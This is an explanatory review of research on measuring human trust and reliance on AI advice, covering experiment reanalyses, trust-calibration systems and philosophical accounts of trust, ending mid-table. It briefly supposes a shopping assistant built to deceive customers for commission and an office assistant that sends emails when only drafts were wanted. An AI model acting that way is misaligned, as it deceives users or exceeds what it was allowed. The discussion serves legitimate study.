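Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with various kinds of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that following it every time would have beaten every group's actual performance. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own performance, so participants had almost no chance to improve on the AI.

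Dividing the loss did distinguish two conditions in that experiment. Participants who saw a heatmap of important words had about the same reliance loss as those who learned the AI's accuracy, but those who learned the accuracy had less discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people work out when to follow the AI. It is not obvious how, since the accuracy is a single overall figure that applies equally to every review.

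The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice did better than either the AI or people alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations that help people recognise those questions would therefore be more useful than a general warning against overreliance.

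In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who made their own prediction first had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

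That result matters because the RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated without a person's first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reports that in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed, people decided before they saw the advice. If deciding first changes how much people rely on the AI, the ratios may describe more careful users than those who go straight to a chatbot.

The benchmark is also hard to calculate from real data. When every hotel review is different, a researcher cannot see how often the AI is right on reviews exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats the observed outcomes as if the ideal decision-maker could have known them. On the hundred tasks, this method would set the benchmark at 95 instead of 90, because the user and the assistant are both wrong on only five. The upper bound can therefore count bad luck as poor discrimination.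 Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a lower bound, which groups similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

The framework also assumes that a person must choose either their own answer or the AI's, but someone estimating a house price can settle on a figure between the two. And it does not distinguish discrimination loss that comes from misjudging the AI from loss that comes from misjudging oneself.

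### How well trust ratings predict behaviour

A short trust questionnaire probably can't replace counting what people do, because trust ratings seem to predict behaviour only weakly. In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or agreed with it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, though the highest came from an experiment with six participants. Their weighted average was 0.15, so differences in trust account for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour.

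*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later version of the review, also describes the average correlation as "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did. Ratings and behaviour can therefore move in the same direction and still be poor substitutes for each other.

Where people look may be a better sign of trust than whether they follow advice. Patton found that people who trusted the automation more tended to monitor it less with their eyes, with an average correlation of −0.31. But this average comes from just three correlations in two studies, which had 35 and six participants.

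The link between trust and reliance also depends on the kind of advice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes an experiment with an alarm system. People who had trusted the system more during training were later more likely to accept its all-clear signals (a correlation of 0.31), but their trust had no detectable relationship with how often they acted on its alarms.

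Recent studies of AI advice find at most a modest link between trust and reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people decided whether to approve an expert's recommendation, then talked to an AI. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.209. The person's position before the conversation was a stronger predictor, at 0.479. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, explanations raised the RAIR by nine points, but average trust barely changed (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

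*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, reports an overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI. Within individual explanation conditions, though, the correlation was negative, at −0.35 in two and a non-significant −0.17 in another. Pooling can produce this reversal when groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even if the more trusting people within each group agree with the AI less.

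Trust can influence behaviour even when the two are weakly correlated, because behaviour also depends on workload and self-confidence. In the hundred-task example, anyone who expects the assistant to beat their own 70% hands over the task. Users who expect 75%, 84% and 95% therefore rely on it equally despite their different ratings, even though their reliance depends entirely on what they expect. Most of the correlations also compare different people rather than the same person at different times. Among 18 operators in Lee and Moray's plant, those with higher trust used the automation slightly less, with correlations of −0.17 to −0.23. An individual operator might still have used it more on days when they trusted it more.

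### Confusion over terms

According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, researchers use "appropriate reliance" interchangeably with "appropriate trust" and often treat it as simply adopting the AI's advice. From 729 search results, the review kept 22 experiments that had some objective measure of appropriate reliance. It excluded those that measured only reliance, for example through agreement or switching.

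Even these studies had no common measure:

| Measure | Studies using it, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Overreliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Underreliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |

The same decision can receive different labels. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, sees the AI's right one and adopts it. Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, in which this is appropriate reliance. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, who call it correct AI reliance. The remaining two used a scheme focused on how far the AI dominates people's decisions, in which it is "beneficial over-reliance". If the person and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this is overreliance in the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues leave the case out.

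Papers can also report the same questionnaire result under different names. *Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of 0.425 involving ratings of "subjective trust". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation, with the same supporting statistics, but calls the ratings "subjective reliance". Readers who search for evidence on both trust and reliance could easily count this result twice.

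### Whether experiments can show that people decide badly

Even a study with consistent terms may not show how well people decide. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), two of whom are Guo's co-authors, make this case in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, later retitled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They argue that researchers can attribute poor results to bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might happen, how the researchers will score each choice, and enough about the AI to judge how likely each outcome is.

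In one of the paper's examples, a traveller uses an AI's forecast of delays to decide whether to book a flight. Suppose the chance of delay is 40%. If booking a late flight and not booking an on-time one each cost 50 cents, booking loses 20 cents on average and not booking loses 30, so the traveller should book. Under another payoff rule in the paper, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late, while not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Booking then loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2, so the traveller should not book. Because the better choice depends on the rule, a researcher who never states it cannot call either choice a mistake.

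Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, against this standard. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Seven of the 39 used the same rule to pay participants and to judge their answers. At least 14 paid everyone a flat rate, so participants had no financial reason to aim for the result the researchers wanted.

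The standard also affects how to interpret the low RAIR described above, which Schemmer and colleagues called a severe degree of underreliance. They paid participants for each right answer, so the payoff was clear, but did not tell them how accurate the AI was. The AI was right on only half the reviews, slightly less often than the participants themselves, and participants had only two practice reviews with feedback from which to learn this. The low RAIR means that participants missed many chances to correct a mistake, but they may still have judged reasonably from what they knew.

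Likewise, in the example of the hundred tasks, a user who knows only that the assistant is right 84% of the time does best to follow it on every task. The 6-point loss then comes from not knowing about the unusual tasks, rather than from poor reasoning. If the user has been told that the assistant is right on 95% of the usual tasks but only 40% of the unusual ones, the same loss is evidence of a bad decision.

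Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal, but Hullman and colleagues answer several likely objections. One is that leaving the payoff vague makes an experiment more realistic, because people have their own goals in everyday life. They reply that participants do not bring those goals into the laboratory. A real traveller may care about arriving in time for an important event, while a participant with no flight to catch must guess what the researchers want. Participants who guess differently may then behave differently, and the researchers cannot tell whether the differences come from those guesses or from good or bad judgement.

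Hullman and colleagues use the ideal decision-maker as a benchmark for measuring how far people fall short. This answers another objection, that real people do not calculate expected payoffs, because the benchmark does not assume that they do. Hullman and colleagues also accept that a study without a clear payoff can still show whether an AI changes people's decisions.

*Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?* (2025), which is not a reply to Hullman and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. It warns that the standard of rationality may itself be wrong for the task, drawing on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that how well a rule of thumb works depends heavily on the environment in which people use it. The user's rule of always following the assistant illustrates this, since it loses 6 points on the hundred tasks but would lose none if they were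 all routine.

But researchers can work out those costs only after specifying the mix of tasks and what a right answer is worth, which is much of what Hullman and colleagues ask for. They say that researchers who reject their standard should defend an alternative with equal rigour. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims that participants decided badly, but it is much harder to meet outside the laboratory, where people may not agree on the payoff.

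## Measuring trust while the system is in use

Researchers calculate most of the measures above after the work is over, which is too late to stop anyone from following bad advice. A system that measured trust during use could step in while the user was still deciding.

### Warnings based on what people choose

In an early system, described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) inferred trust from people's choices, without a questionnaire. They reasoned that people who hand a task to a machine must think it will do better than they would. If the machine is worse than the person at that task, their rule classifies the choice as overtrust.

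They tested the rule with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm reduced this to 50%, while participants had heard that people average 75%. During the storm, the system warned anyone who chose automatic inspection after also choosing it at either of the previous two checkpoints. Different groups received different warnings:

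| Warning | Inspected manually in the storm | Correct in the storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 62% |
| Text | 63% | 72% |

Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's reliability, but participants without warnings did not significantly change their behaviour when reliability dropped. The text warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. It also significantly improved how well people's reports distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, although the differences in plain accuracy were not significant. Because this warning is close to an instruction, people may have followed it without trusting the drone any less. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants, who strayed from the route and ran out of time.

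The rule works only if the system has data showing whether the person or the machine is better at the task. With that data, it would flag all 20 unusual tasks in the hundred-task example, because the user hands them over despite being right more often alone. But if the tasks came in random order, only about seven of the 20 would follow another unusual task closely enough to trigger a warning. The rule is better suited to a storm, which makes the machine worse for a while, than to occasional hard tasks.

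### Estimating both sides of the gap

*CRiDiT*, a study from September 2026, describes a chatbot that estimates the user's trust (H) and the system's trustworthiness (M) at each step, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot reports overtrust when H − M is above a threshold, and undertrust when H − M is below the negative of that threshold.

M starts at 0.925, the underlying language model's score on the MMLU benchmark. A hidden observer then revises it by marking events in the conversation as good or bad and giving each a severity. The system turns each event into three weights, for "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and combines them with the weights it already has. M is the weight for "trustworthy" plus half the weight for "undecided". By the study's formulas, a flaw of the greatest severity at the start would have this effect:

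| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Undecided | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.850 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.925 |
| Evidence from the flaw | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.442 | – |
| Combined | 0.699 | 0.235 | 0.066 | 0.73 |

To combine the evidence, the chatbot multiplies each starting weight by each weight from the flaw. One product, 0.850 × 0.504 = 0.43, comes from conflicting evidence. The standard rule in Dempster–Shafer theory, the branch of statistics used here, discards such conflict and rescales the rest, which would leave M at 0.81. The chatbot uses PCR5 instead, which divides the conflict between the two sides in proportion to the weights that produced it, so negative evidence counts for more.

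H starts from a questionnaire. After each response, the user accepts or rejects it and rates its reliability and predictability, their self-confidence and how critical the task is. The system forms one subjective logic opinion from the running count of acceptances and rejections and another from the ratings. It then combines them, giving the first a weight of 0.845 and the second 0.155, so the ratings have little influence. Their range is also narrow, since top marks for reliability and predictability correspond to an expected probability of only 0.70.

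The formula for combining the two opinions leaves out a term from Jøsang's original, which can change the result by more than the warning threshold. Suppose a user has accepted three responses and rejected one, with a base rate of 0.55, and gives ratings that correspond to a base rate of 0.40. The combined base rate should lie between 0.40 and 0.55, but the shortened formula can put it at 0.71. With ratings of 5 for self-confidence and 6 for everything else, H is then 0.73 but should be at most 0.67.

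### How the threshold decides the number of warnings

In the following invented conversation, the user's trust rises over the first four steps while the system's performance gets worse:

| Step | H | M | Gap | Threshold of 0.06 | Threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 | −0.26 | Undertrust | Undertrust |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.84 | −0.10 | Undertrust | No warning |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.73 | +0.07 | Overtrust | No warning |
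| 4 | 0.82 | 0.60 | +0.22 | Overtrust | Overtrust |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +0.02 | No warning | No warning |

The lower threshold produces four warnings and the higher one produces two, from the same behaviour. The study set its thresholds at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the chatbot would respond most readily where the risk was greatest. The gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of 144 steps. Legal tasks had the lowest rate, 64%, despite having the lowest threshold, because their gaps were smaller. A threshold of about 0.15 would have cut the overall rate to half.

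Some warnings may reflect only noise. Suppose H and M each have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if the user's trust were exactly right, the gap would exceed 0.06 on about 40% of steps, but 0.15 on only 3%. The study recommends that a future version account for the uncertainty of both estimates or the usual size of the gaps.

No threshold can detect an error that H and M share. In the hundred-task example, if M were estimated from the assistant's overall success rate, H and M would both be 0.84 and the gap would be zero on every task. Estimating M separately for each kind of task would give gaps of −0.11 on routine tasks and +0.44 on unusual ones. A threshold of 0.06 would then produce a warning on all hundred tasks, but the 80 warnings on routine tasks would be useless because the user already hands those tasks over. A threshold of 0.15 would produce only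 the 20 useful warnings, on the unusual tasks.

The chatbot also showed M to its users, which makes shared errors more likely. A user who adopted that figure would appear perfectly calibrated however wrong the figure was.

### What happened in fifteen sessions

Five people tried the chatbot in each of the three settings, using artificial data. Every session began with M at 0.925 and H between 0.54 and 0.75, so the chatbot classified every user as undertrusting it before it had done anything for them.

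When the chatbot detected overtrust, it told the user to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. This warning on its own left H unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. A general warning might fail even if it lowered trust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which an intervention reduced people's general trust in AI as a source of information but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning.

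The design also includes instructions for the language model to explain its uncertainty and limits in response to overtrust, and to correct a flaw or explain more in response to undertrust. In the study, the hidden observer chose when to send these instructions and did not always follow this plan. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six overtrust steps where the observer used them, while explanations that only added information narrowed it on one of four.

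The result for corrections was almost inevitable, because the observer recorded each correction as good evidence, which raised M. Users' trust rose on three of the six steps. A better answer deserves more trust, but these figures do not show that anyone became more careful. The order of the updates also exaggerates overtrust, because M falls before the user sees a flawed response and H can change only afterwards. Even a user who spots the flaw at once may therefore appear to overtrust the system for one step.

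Better evidence shows that adapting to a user's trust can help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people to rate their trust in an AI after each of 30 problems, once they had learned the right answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The researchers then had the AI give reasons for its advice when trust was low and reasons to doubt it when trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Their method responds only to the level of trust, so it does not need an estimate of M. It does need regular ratings, because the researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from features of the interaction.

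### How asking about trust can change it

Frequent questions can affect the people who answer them. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, gave people a reasoning test. After each item, some rated their confidence in their answer and others compared the colours of two squares. Rating confidence made no difference to average scores, but its effect depended on how well people had expected to do. It improved the scores of people with high expectations in one experiment and lowered the scores of people with low expectations in another.

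The word "confident" may itself cause the effect. Asking people how confident they were that the squares matched had a similar effect to asking how confident they were in their answers. Asking how *likely* an answer was to be right had no significant effect, although the results for the "confident" and "likely" wordings did not differ significantly.

This matters for the chatbot because it asks users about their self-confidence at every step. If the question makes confident users better at the task and unconfident ones worse, it changes how much each group should rely on the AI. The participants also had to think aloud, and *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* cites evidence that this can affect performance too. In that paper's own experiment, which used a simple visual task, confidence ratings given after each decision had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy,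 but ratings given together with the decision made people less accurate.

In a lighter method, called dynamic reporting in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. This interrupts them less, but it measures only changes in trust, so there is no level to compare with M.

Another option is to observe what people do. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a chatbot into which the researchers had planted plausible false information. Those who accepted more of it tended to copy whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot's answers, while more careful users read the answers closely and copied selectively. A system could look for these habits without asking users any questions.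 However, the habits are signs of reliance rather than trust itself, and someone might copy a whole passage to check it elsewhere.

### Learning from outcomes when to follow the AI

The method in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) uses past results to learn whose opinion to follow. It does not estimate what the user thinks of the AI.

A bandit algorithm takes its name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best while playing them. In a contextual bandit, the best choice also depends on information available before each turn. The algorithm repeats four steps:

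1. It receives the context, such as the facts of a case and the opinions of the person and the AI.
2. It estimates the reward for each option in that context.
3. It chooses an option, sometimes trying one it knows less about.
4. It learns the reward for that option and updates its estimates.

One version, LinUCB, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of options it has seldom tried in similar contexts. If the only context is the kind of task, an option tried n times on that kind of task gets a bonus of 1/√n. Suppose that on unusual tasks the assistant's answer has been right in two of four tries, for a score of 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, and the user's in 11 of 16, for 0.69 + 0.25 = 0.94. LinUCB chooses the assistant's answer despite its lower average because four tries are not much evidence, though any such experiment risks a mistake on a real task. If that answer is wrong, the assistant's score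 falls to 0.85 and LinUCB chooses the user's answer next time.

Henrique and Santos have the algorithm choose directly among the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and then mark an opinion as one to trust if it matches the chosen answer. They measure poor calibration by the "trust calibration distance", the highest possible reward minus the reward obtained. On the hundred tasks, the user who always follows the assistant has a distance of 16 points. The best available strategy still has a distance of 10, because this measure, unlike the payoff benchmark of Guo and colleagues, compares a user's reward with what perfect hindsight would have earned.

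### Gains on recorded decisions

Henrique and Santos tested three algorithms, LinUCB, a decision tree and a small neural network, on data from earlier experiments. People had predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release, or diagnosed lesions from colonoscopy videos. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times with the cases in different orders. The table gives the share of the maximum reward for one group from each of the first two experiments and for all the colonoscopy cases:

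| Data | AI alone | People with AI advice | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating | 70% | 64% | 94% (LinUCB) |
| Defendants | 60% | 58% | 68% (decision tree) |
| Colonoscopy | 73% | 69% | 91% (neural network) |

Henrique and Santos report gains of 10% to 38%, which roughly match the gains over the AI alone. In the main results, the gains over people who had the AI's advice range from 14% to 51%. However, a different algorithm performed best on each dataset, and choosing the wrong one could give worse results than using none. The decision tree scored only 40% on the speed-dating data.

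Much of the gain may have nothing to do with trust. In all three groups of the first speed-dating experiment, the AI was right on exactly 70% of trials and the decision tree on exactly 40%, however the researchers shuffled the cases. These rates would be identical if everyone had judged the same small set of profiles and the tree had always given the same answer. LinUCB could then have reached 94% largely by learning the right answer for each repeated profile, which would not help with a new one.

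The defendant results have a similar problem. The decision tree's score did not vary there either, and it equals the score for predicting zero risk for every defendant, which would not help a judge decide when to trust the AI. The scoring rule awards 100 points minus the distance between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is either 0 or 100. Like the weighted accuracy of Vafa and colleagues, this rule rewards false certainty. If the true risk is 30%, a prediction of 0 earns 70 points on average, while a prediction of 30 earns only 58.

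Even a sound version would need quick feedback on whether each answer was right. Henrique and Santos assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, and acknowledge that real outcomes may come late or never. A released defendant may break the terms of release months later, and one kept in jail has no chance to break them. If results for the hundred tasks arrived only at the end of the day, the algorithm could not use them to help with any of those tasks.

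In these tests, Henrique and Santos replayed decisions that people had already made, so nobody saw the algorithm's recommendations. In live use, people would see whether the recommendations worked and might trust the algorithm more or less as a result. Srinivasan and Thomason make this objection to an earlier bandit method, which assumes that people's reliance on a given kind of help stays stable. A user who learned to follow the algorithm without question would be trusting a second system instead of judging the AI, and somebody would then have to measure that system's reliability too.

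## Whether predicting a system is the same as trusting it

Most of the measures so far treat trust as a prediction, or infer it from choices that depend on a prediction. Many philosophers object that trusting someone is different from being able to predict them. People can predict what a habitual liar will do without trusting the liar, and they may trust a new colleague before they know what the colleague will do. If these examples are sound, a low expectation error is neither sufficient nor necessary for trust.

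### The predictable deceiver and the new colleague

Suppose a company advertises a shopping assistant that finds the best product for each customer, but builds it to recommend whichever product earns the company the largest commission. That product is the best one in 30 cases out of 100. A customer who has worked out how the assistant chooses can predict all 100 recommendations, but does not trust it to find the best product.

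Whether this is a problem for a measure depends on what researchers ask the customer to predict. If they ask which product the assistant will recommend, the customer's expectation error is zero, and a measure that equates accurate prediction with trust will record complete trust. The formula from Bisconti and colleagues has this flaw because it gives full perceived trustworthiness to any system that behaves exactly as expected. If researchers instead ask how likely the recommended product is to be the best, the customer answers 30%, which is still accurate but shows little trust in the assistant. Another customer, who believes the advertisement and answers 90%, overtrusts the assistant by 60 percentage points. Researchers therefore need the expectation itself to measure how much a customer trusts the assistant, because expectation error measures only how accurate that trust is.

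The example of the new colleague has a similar problem. A manager who gives the colleague an important client may expect a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. The manager trusts the colleague despite an error of 30 points, but this only shows that trust can be badly calibrated. The example would be stronger if the manager had no basis for any prediction, but most new colleagues have been interviewed and have provided references, and the manager may know how earlier recruits turned out. In subjective logic, the manager's opinion would combine a high base rate with high uncertainty.

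Therapeutic trust is a harder case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, parents let teenagers use the family car in the hope of making them more responsible, although they think the teenagers may well abuse their trust. Suppose the parents see a 40% chance that all will go well, which they value at 10 points, and a 60% chance of trouble, which they value at −10. Lending the car is then worth −2 points on average. If it also makes the teenager more responsible later, and the parents value that at 5 points, they should lend the car.

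The expected benefit explains the parents' decision, but they still expect trouble. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* presents such cases as a challenge to theories in which trusting people to do something involves believing that they will do it. A defender of those theories could answer that the parents are only acting as if they trusted the teenager. The question seldom arises with software, because giving an assistant a task does not normally make it more responsible.

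### Trust and mere reliance

Baier (1986) argues in *Trust and Antitrust* that to trust people is to rely on their good will, but that we can also rely on them for many other reasons. Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Similarly, after someone poisons food in a local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. They can count on security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit, without trusting anyone.

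Relying on someone's good will may be neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people seem to trust strangers without assuming any good will, and that a con artist relies on a victim's kindness without trusting the victim. Some philosophers therefore look at what the truster expects. Margaret Urban Walker distinguishes predictive expectations, about what people will do, from normative expectations, about what they should do. Someone who lends money to a relative with a terrible record of repayment may believe the relative should repay it without predicting that they will.

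It is also possible to predict what someone will do without trusting them to do it. In an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work, and you eat the leftovers. You can predict that there will be leftovers, but the colleague has not committed to feeding you and does you no wrong by bringing less. If the two of you had planned to eat together, you might reasonably feel betrayed. Hawley concludes that trust involves believing that someone has a commitment and relying on them to meet it.

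Andrew Kirton describes an apparent counterexample even to this account. A sailor in the water after a shipwreck trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, because the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. The rescuers kept to their duty, and the sailor felt betrayed. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition that handles all these cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner allows for two kinds of trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other person will come through, and if they don't, the result can be disappointment but not betrayal. Affective trust adds a normative expectation, so it can end in betrayal. Measures based on expectation error deal with predictive trust.

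Early research on automation included a normative expectation. Bonnie Muir's three expectations closely match a list that the sociologist Bernard Barber published in 1983. Marsh's *Pioneers* (2021), a chapter of a textbook on trust, quotes Barber's last item, which concerns people's duty in certain situations to put others' interests before their own. Muir's equivalent is the expectation that the machine will meet its responsibilities. A success rate can serve as the reference value for this expectation only if "success" includes meeting those responsibilities.

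### The case for treating trust as a probability

Gambetta (1988), in *Can we trust trust*, defines trust as a level of subjective probability, meaning a person's estimate of how likely someone else is to perform a particular action. The person makes the estimate before they can monitor the action, and the action affects what they should do. Gambetta adds elsewhere that the action must be beneficial, or at least not harmful, to the person who trusts. Under this definition, being able to predict the shopping assistant's bad recommendations does not count as trusting it.

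This definition makes trust measurable and connects it to decisions. But if trust is only a probability, it is unclear why it needs its own word. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that calling a decision to accept a risk "trust" adds nothing to the description, and that the word should be kept for special relationships such as those between family, friends and lovers.

Wentworth (2023), in *On Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people ought to form beliefs. The phrase "I decided to trust her" is odd if evidence, rather than a decision, should determine what one believes. Wentworth's best guess is that the phrase refers to an implicit contract. Alice commits to telling the truth, you commit to believing her, and you will punish her somehow if her claim turns out to be false. The threat gives Alice a reason to be truthful, which gives you a reason to believe her.

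Wentworth doubts that such contracts often work. Many people cannot keep their side because they are bad at judging whether their own claims are true. The terms are rarely explicit, and it takes effort to prove a claim false and punish the person who made it. The contract also gives someone who discovers a mistake a reason to hide it. Wentworth prefers to ask what process led a person to make a claim. A friend who repeats a news story about a drug provides little evidence that it works, while a friend who checks the methods and statistics of medical studies provides much more. Wentworth argues that once you have thought about that process, you have little further need for "trust".

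Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, accept that the word "trust" would be redundant if it meant only a probability. But they argue that the probability comes from beliefs about another person's competence, willingness and character, and that these beliefs are part of trust. For example, a father who wants to know whether a boy is safe company for his daughter will ask what the boy is like, rather than for the probability of an assault.

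The beliefs behind a low probability also affect what to do about it. Suppose two assistants each give good financial advice 60% of the time. One lacks up-to-date information, and the other favours its maker's products. A user should have the same overall expectation of both, but better information will help only the first. The second will do worst where its maker has a product to sell, so a user who knows about this bias can predict its failures more accurately than one who knows only the 60% figure.

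This is a good argument against reducing trust to a single number, but not against Wentworth, who also looks at the causes behind a claim. A formal model can include such causes, as in Zahedi and colleagues' framework, where a person assigns probabilities to different kinds of agent. Wentworth and Hawley still disagree about obligation. Wentworth treats it mainly as an incentive to tell the truth, while Hawley thinks a broken commitment can also justify feeling betrayed.

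### Whether people can trust machines

If trust requires good will or commitment, it may make no sense to trust a machine. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her examples of agents other than individual people were firms and government bodies, so "artificial" probably did not refer to AI.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version of this view, in which trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense". Its supporters argue that AI systems lack the kind of motives or commitments that trust requires, so people can only rely on them, as they rely on a chair. Some add that talking about trust in AI is misleading or even dangerous.

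People nevertheless seem to treat AI as something they can trust. Everett and colleagues cite a study whose participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. A comparison with a ladder or a calculator would be more informative than these easy contrasts. The result also concerns what people find natural to say, so it does not refute philosophers who think people are making a mistake.

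Even a mistaken belief about a system's motives can affect how people use it. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish performance trust, the belief that a system does its job well, from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, although such weapons could be more efficient. A researcher who measures only expected performance would miss this distrust.

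### Trust in a stated contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues try to keep some of the richer idea of trust without assuming that AI has real intentions. They use "reliance" for machines to which the user attributes no intent, and "trust" for AI because people tend to treat it as if it had intentions, so two people with identical expectations of the same software could differ in whether they trust it or merely rely on it.

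Jacovi and colleagues more usefully propose that trust in AI is always trust in a contract, meaning an explicit or implicit standard the system should meet. An AI system is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the system to that contract if they believe it can do so and accept being vulnerable to what it does. The contract might concern accuracy, privacy or equal treatment of different groups, and they insist that researchers specify which.

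In the hundred-task example, a sensible contract would be that the assistant does better than the user's own 70%. The assistant meets this contract on routine tasks but not on unusual ones. The user expects 84% on every task, so they trust the assistant to meet the contract on both kinds and are wrong about the unusual ones. A second contract might forbid deception. Under that contract, the customer who has worked out how the shopping assistant chooses products has warranted *distrust*. Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust desirable because it lets people use a system despite its flaws.

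They also argue that trusting a model to be correct is different from trusting its overall accuracy. Suppose a model that approves or rejects loans is right half the time. An explanation shows that it is right on 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. A loan officer who follows the model for the first group and does the opposite for the second will be right 90% of the time. The model has not changed, but the officer can now tell when it is likely to be right. Measures of discrimination test this ability.

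Risk is also part of the definition of trust, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with ERASER, a benchmark of language tasks for studying explanations. They found that only two or three of its seven tasks both take people real effort and could cause harm if done wrong. The cut-offs were rough, but many trust experiments could fail the same test.

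A contract can still leave out something important. Baier gives the example of a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. The babysitter may have good will and look after the child perfectly, but has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to them. An AI office assistant that sends emails when its user wanted only drafts would make the same kind of mistake. Parents can forbid painting and a designer can forbid sending, but nobody can list every such rule in advance. Baier points out that trusting people usually means leaving them some discretion, and a measure that checks only the listed rules cannot show whether they use it well.

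### Trust that is right by luck

A person's trust can match a system's performance for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues describe a user who trusts an AI model because it has an attractive interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the model may well be good. But the interface does not make the model accurate, and the user would trust a poor model with the same interface just as much.

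Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, a researcher measures the user's trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far it is warranted. Their evidence that unwarranted trust occurs includes a study in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly increasing their accuracy.

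Suppose a researcher weakens the assistant from the hundred-task example so that it gets only 60% right overall instead of 84%, but leaves its interface alone. Three users then see it handle another hundred tasks:

| User | Expectation before | Expectation after | Change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the results | 84% | 62% | −22 points | 0 | +2 points |
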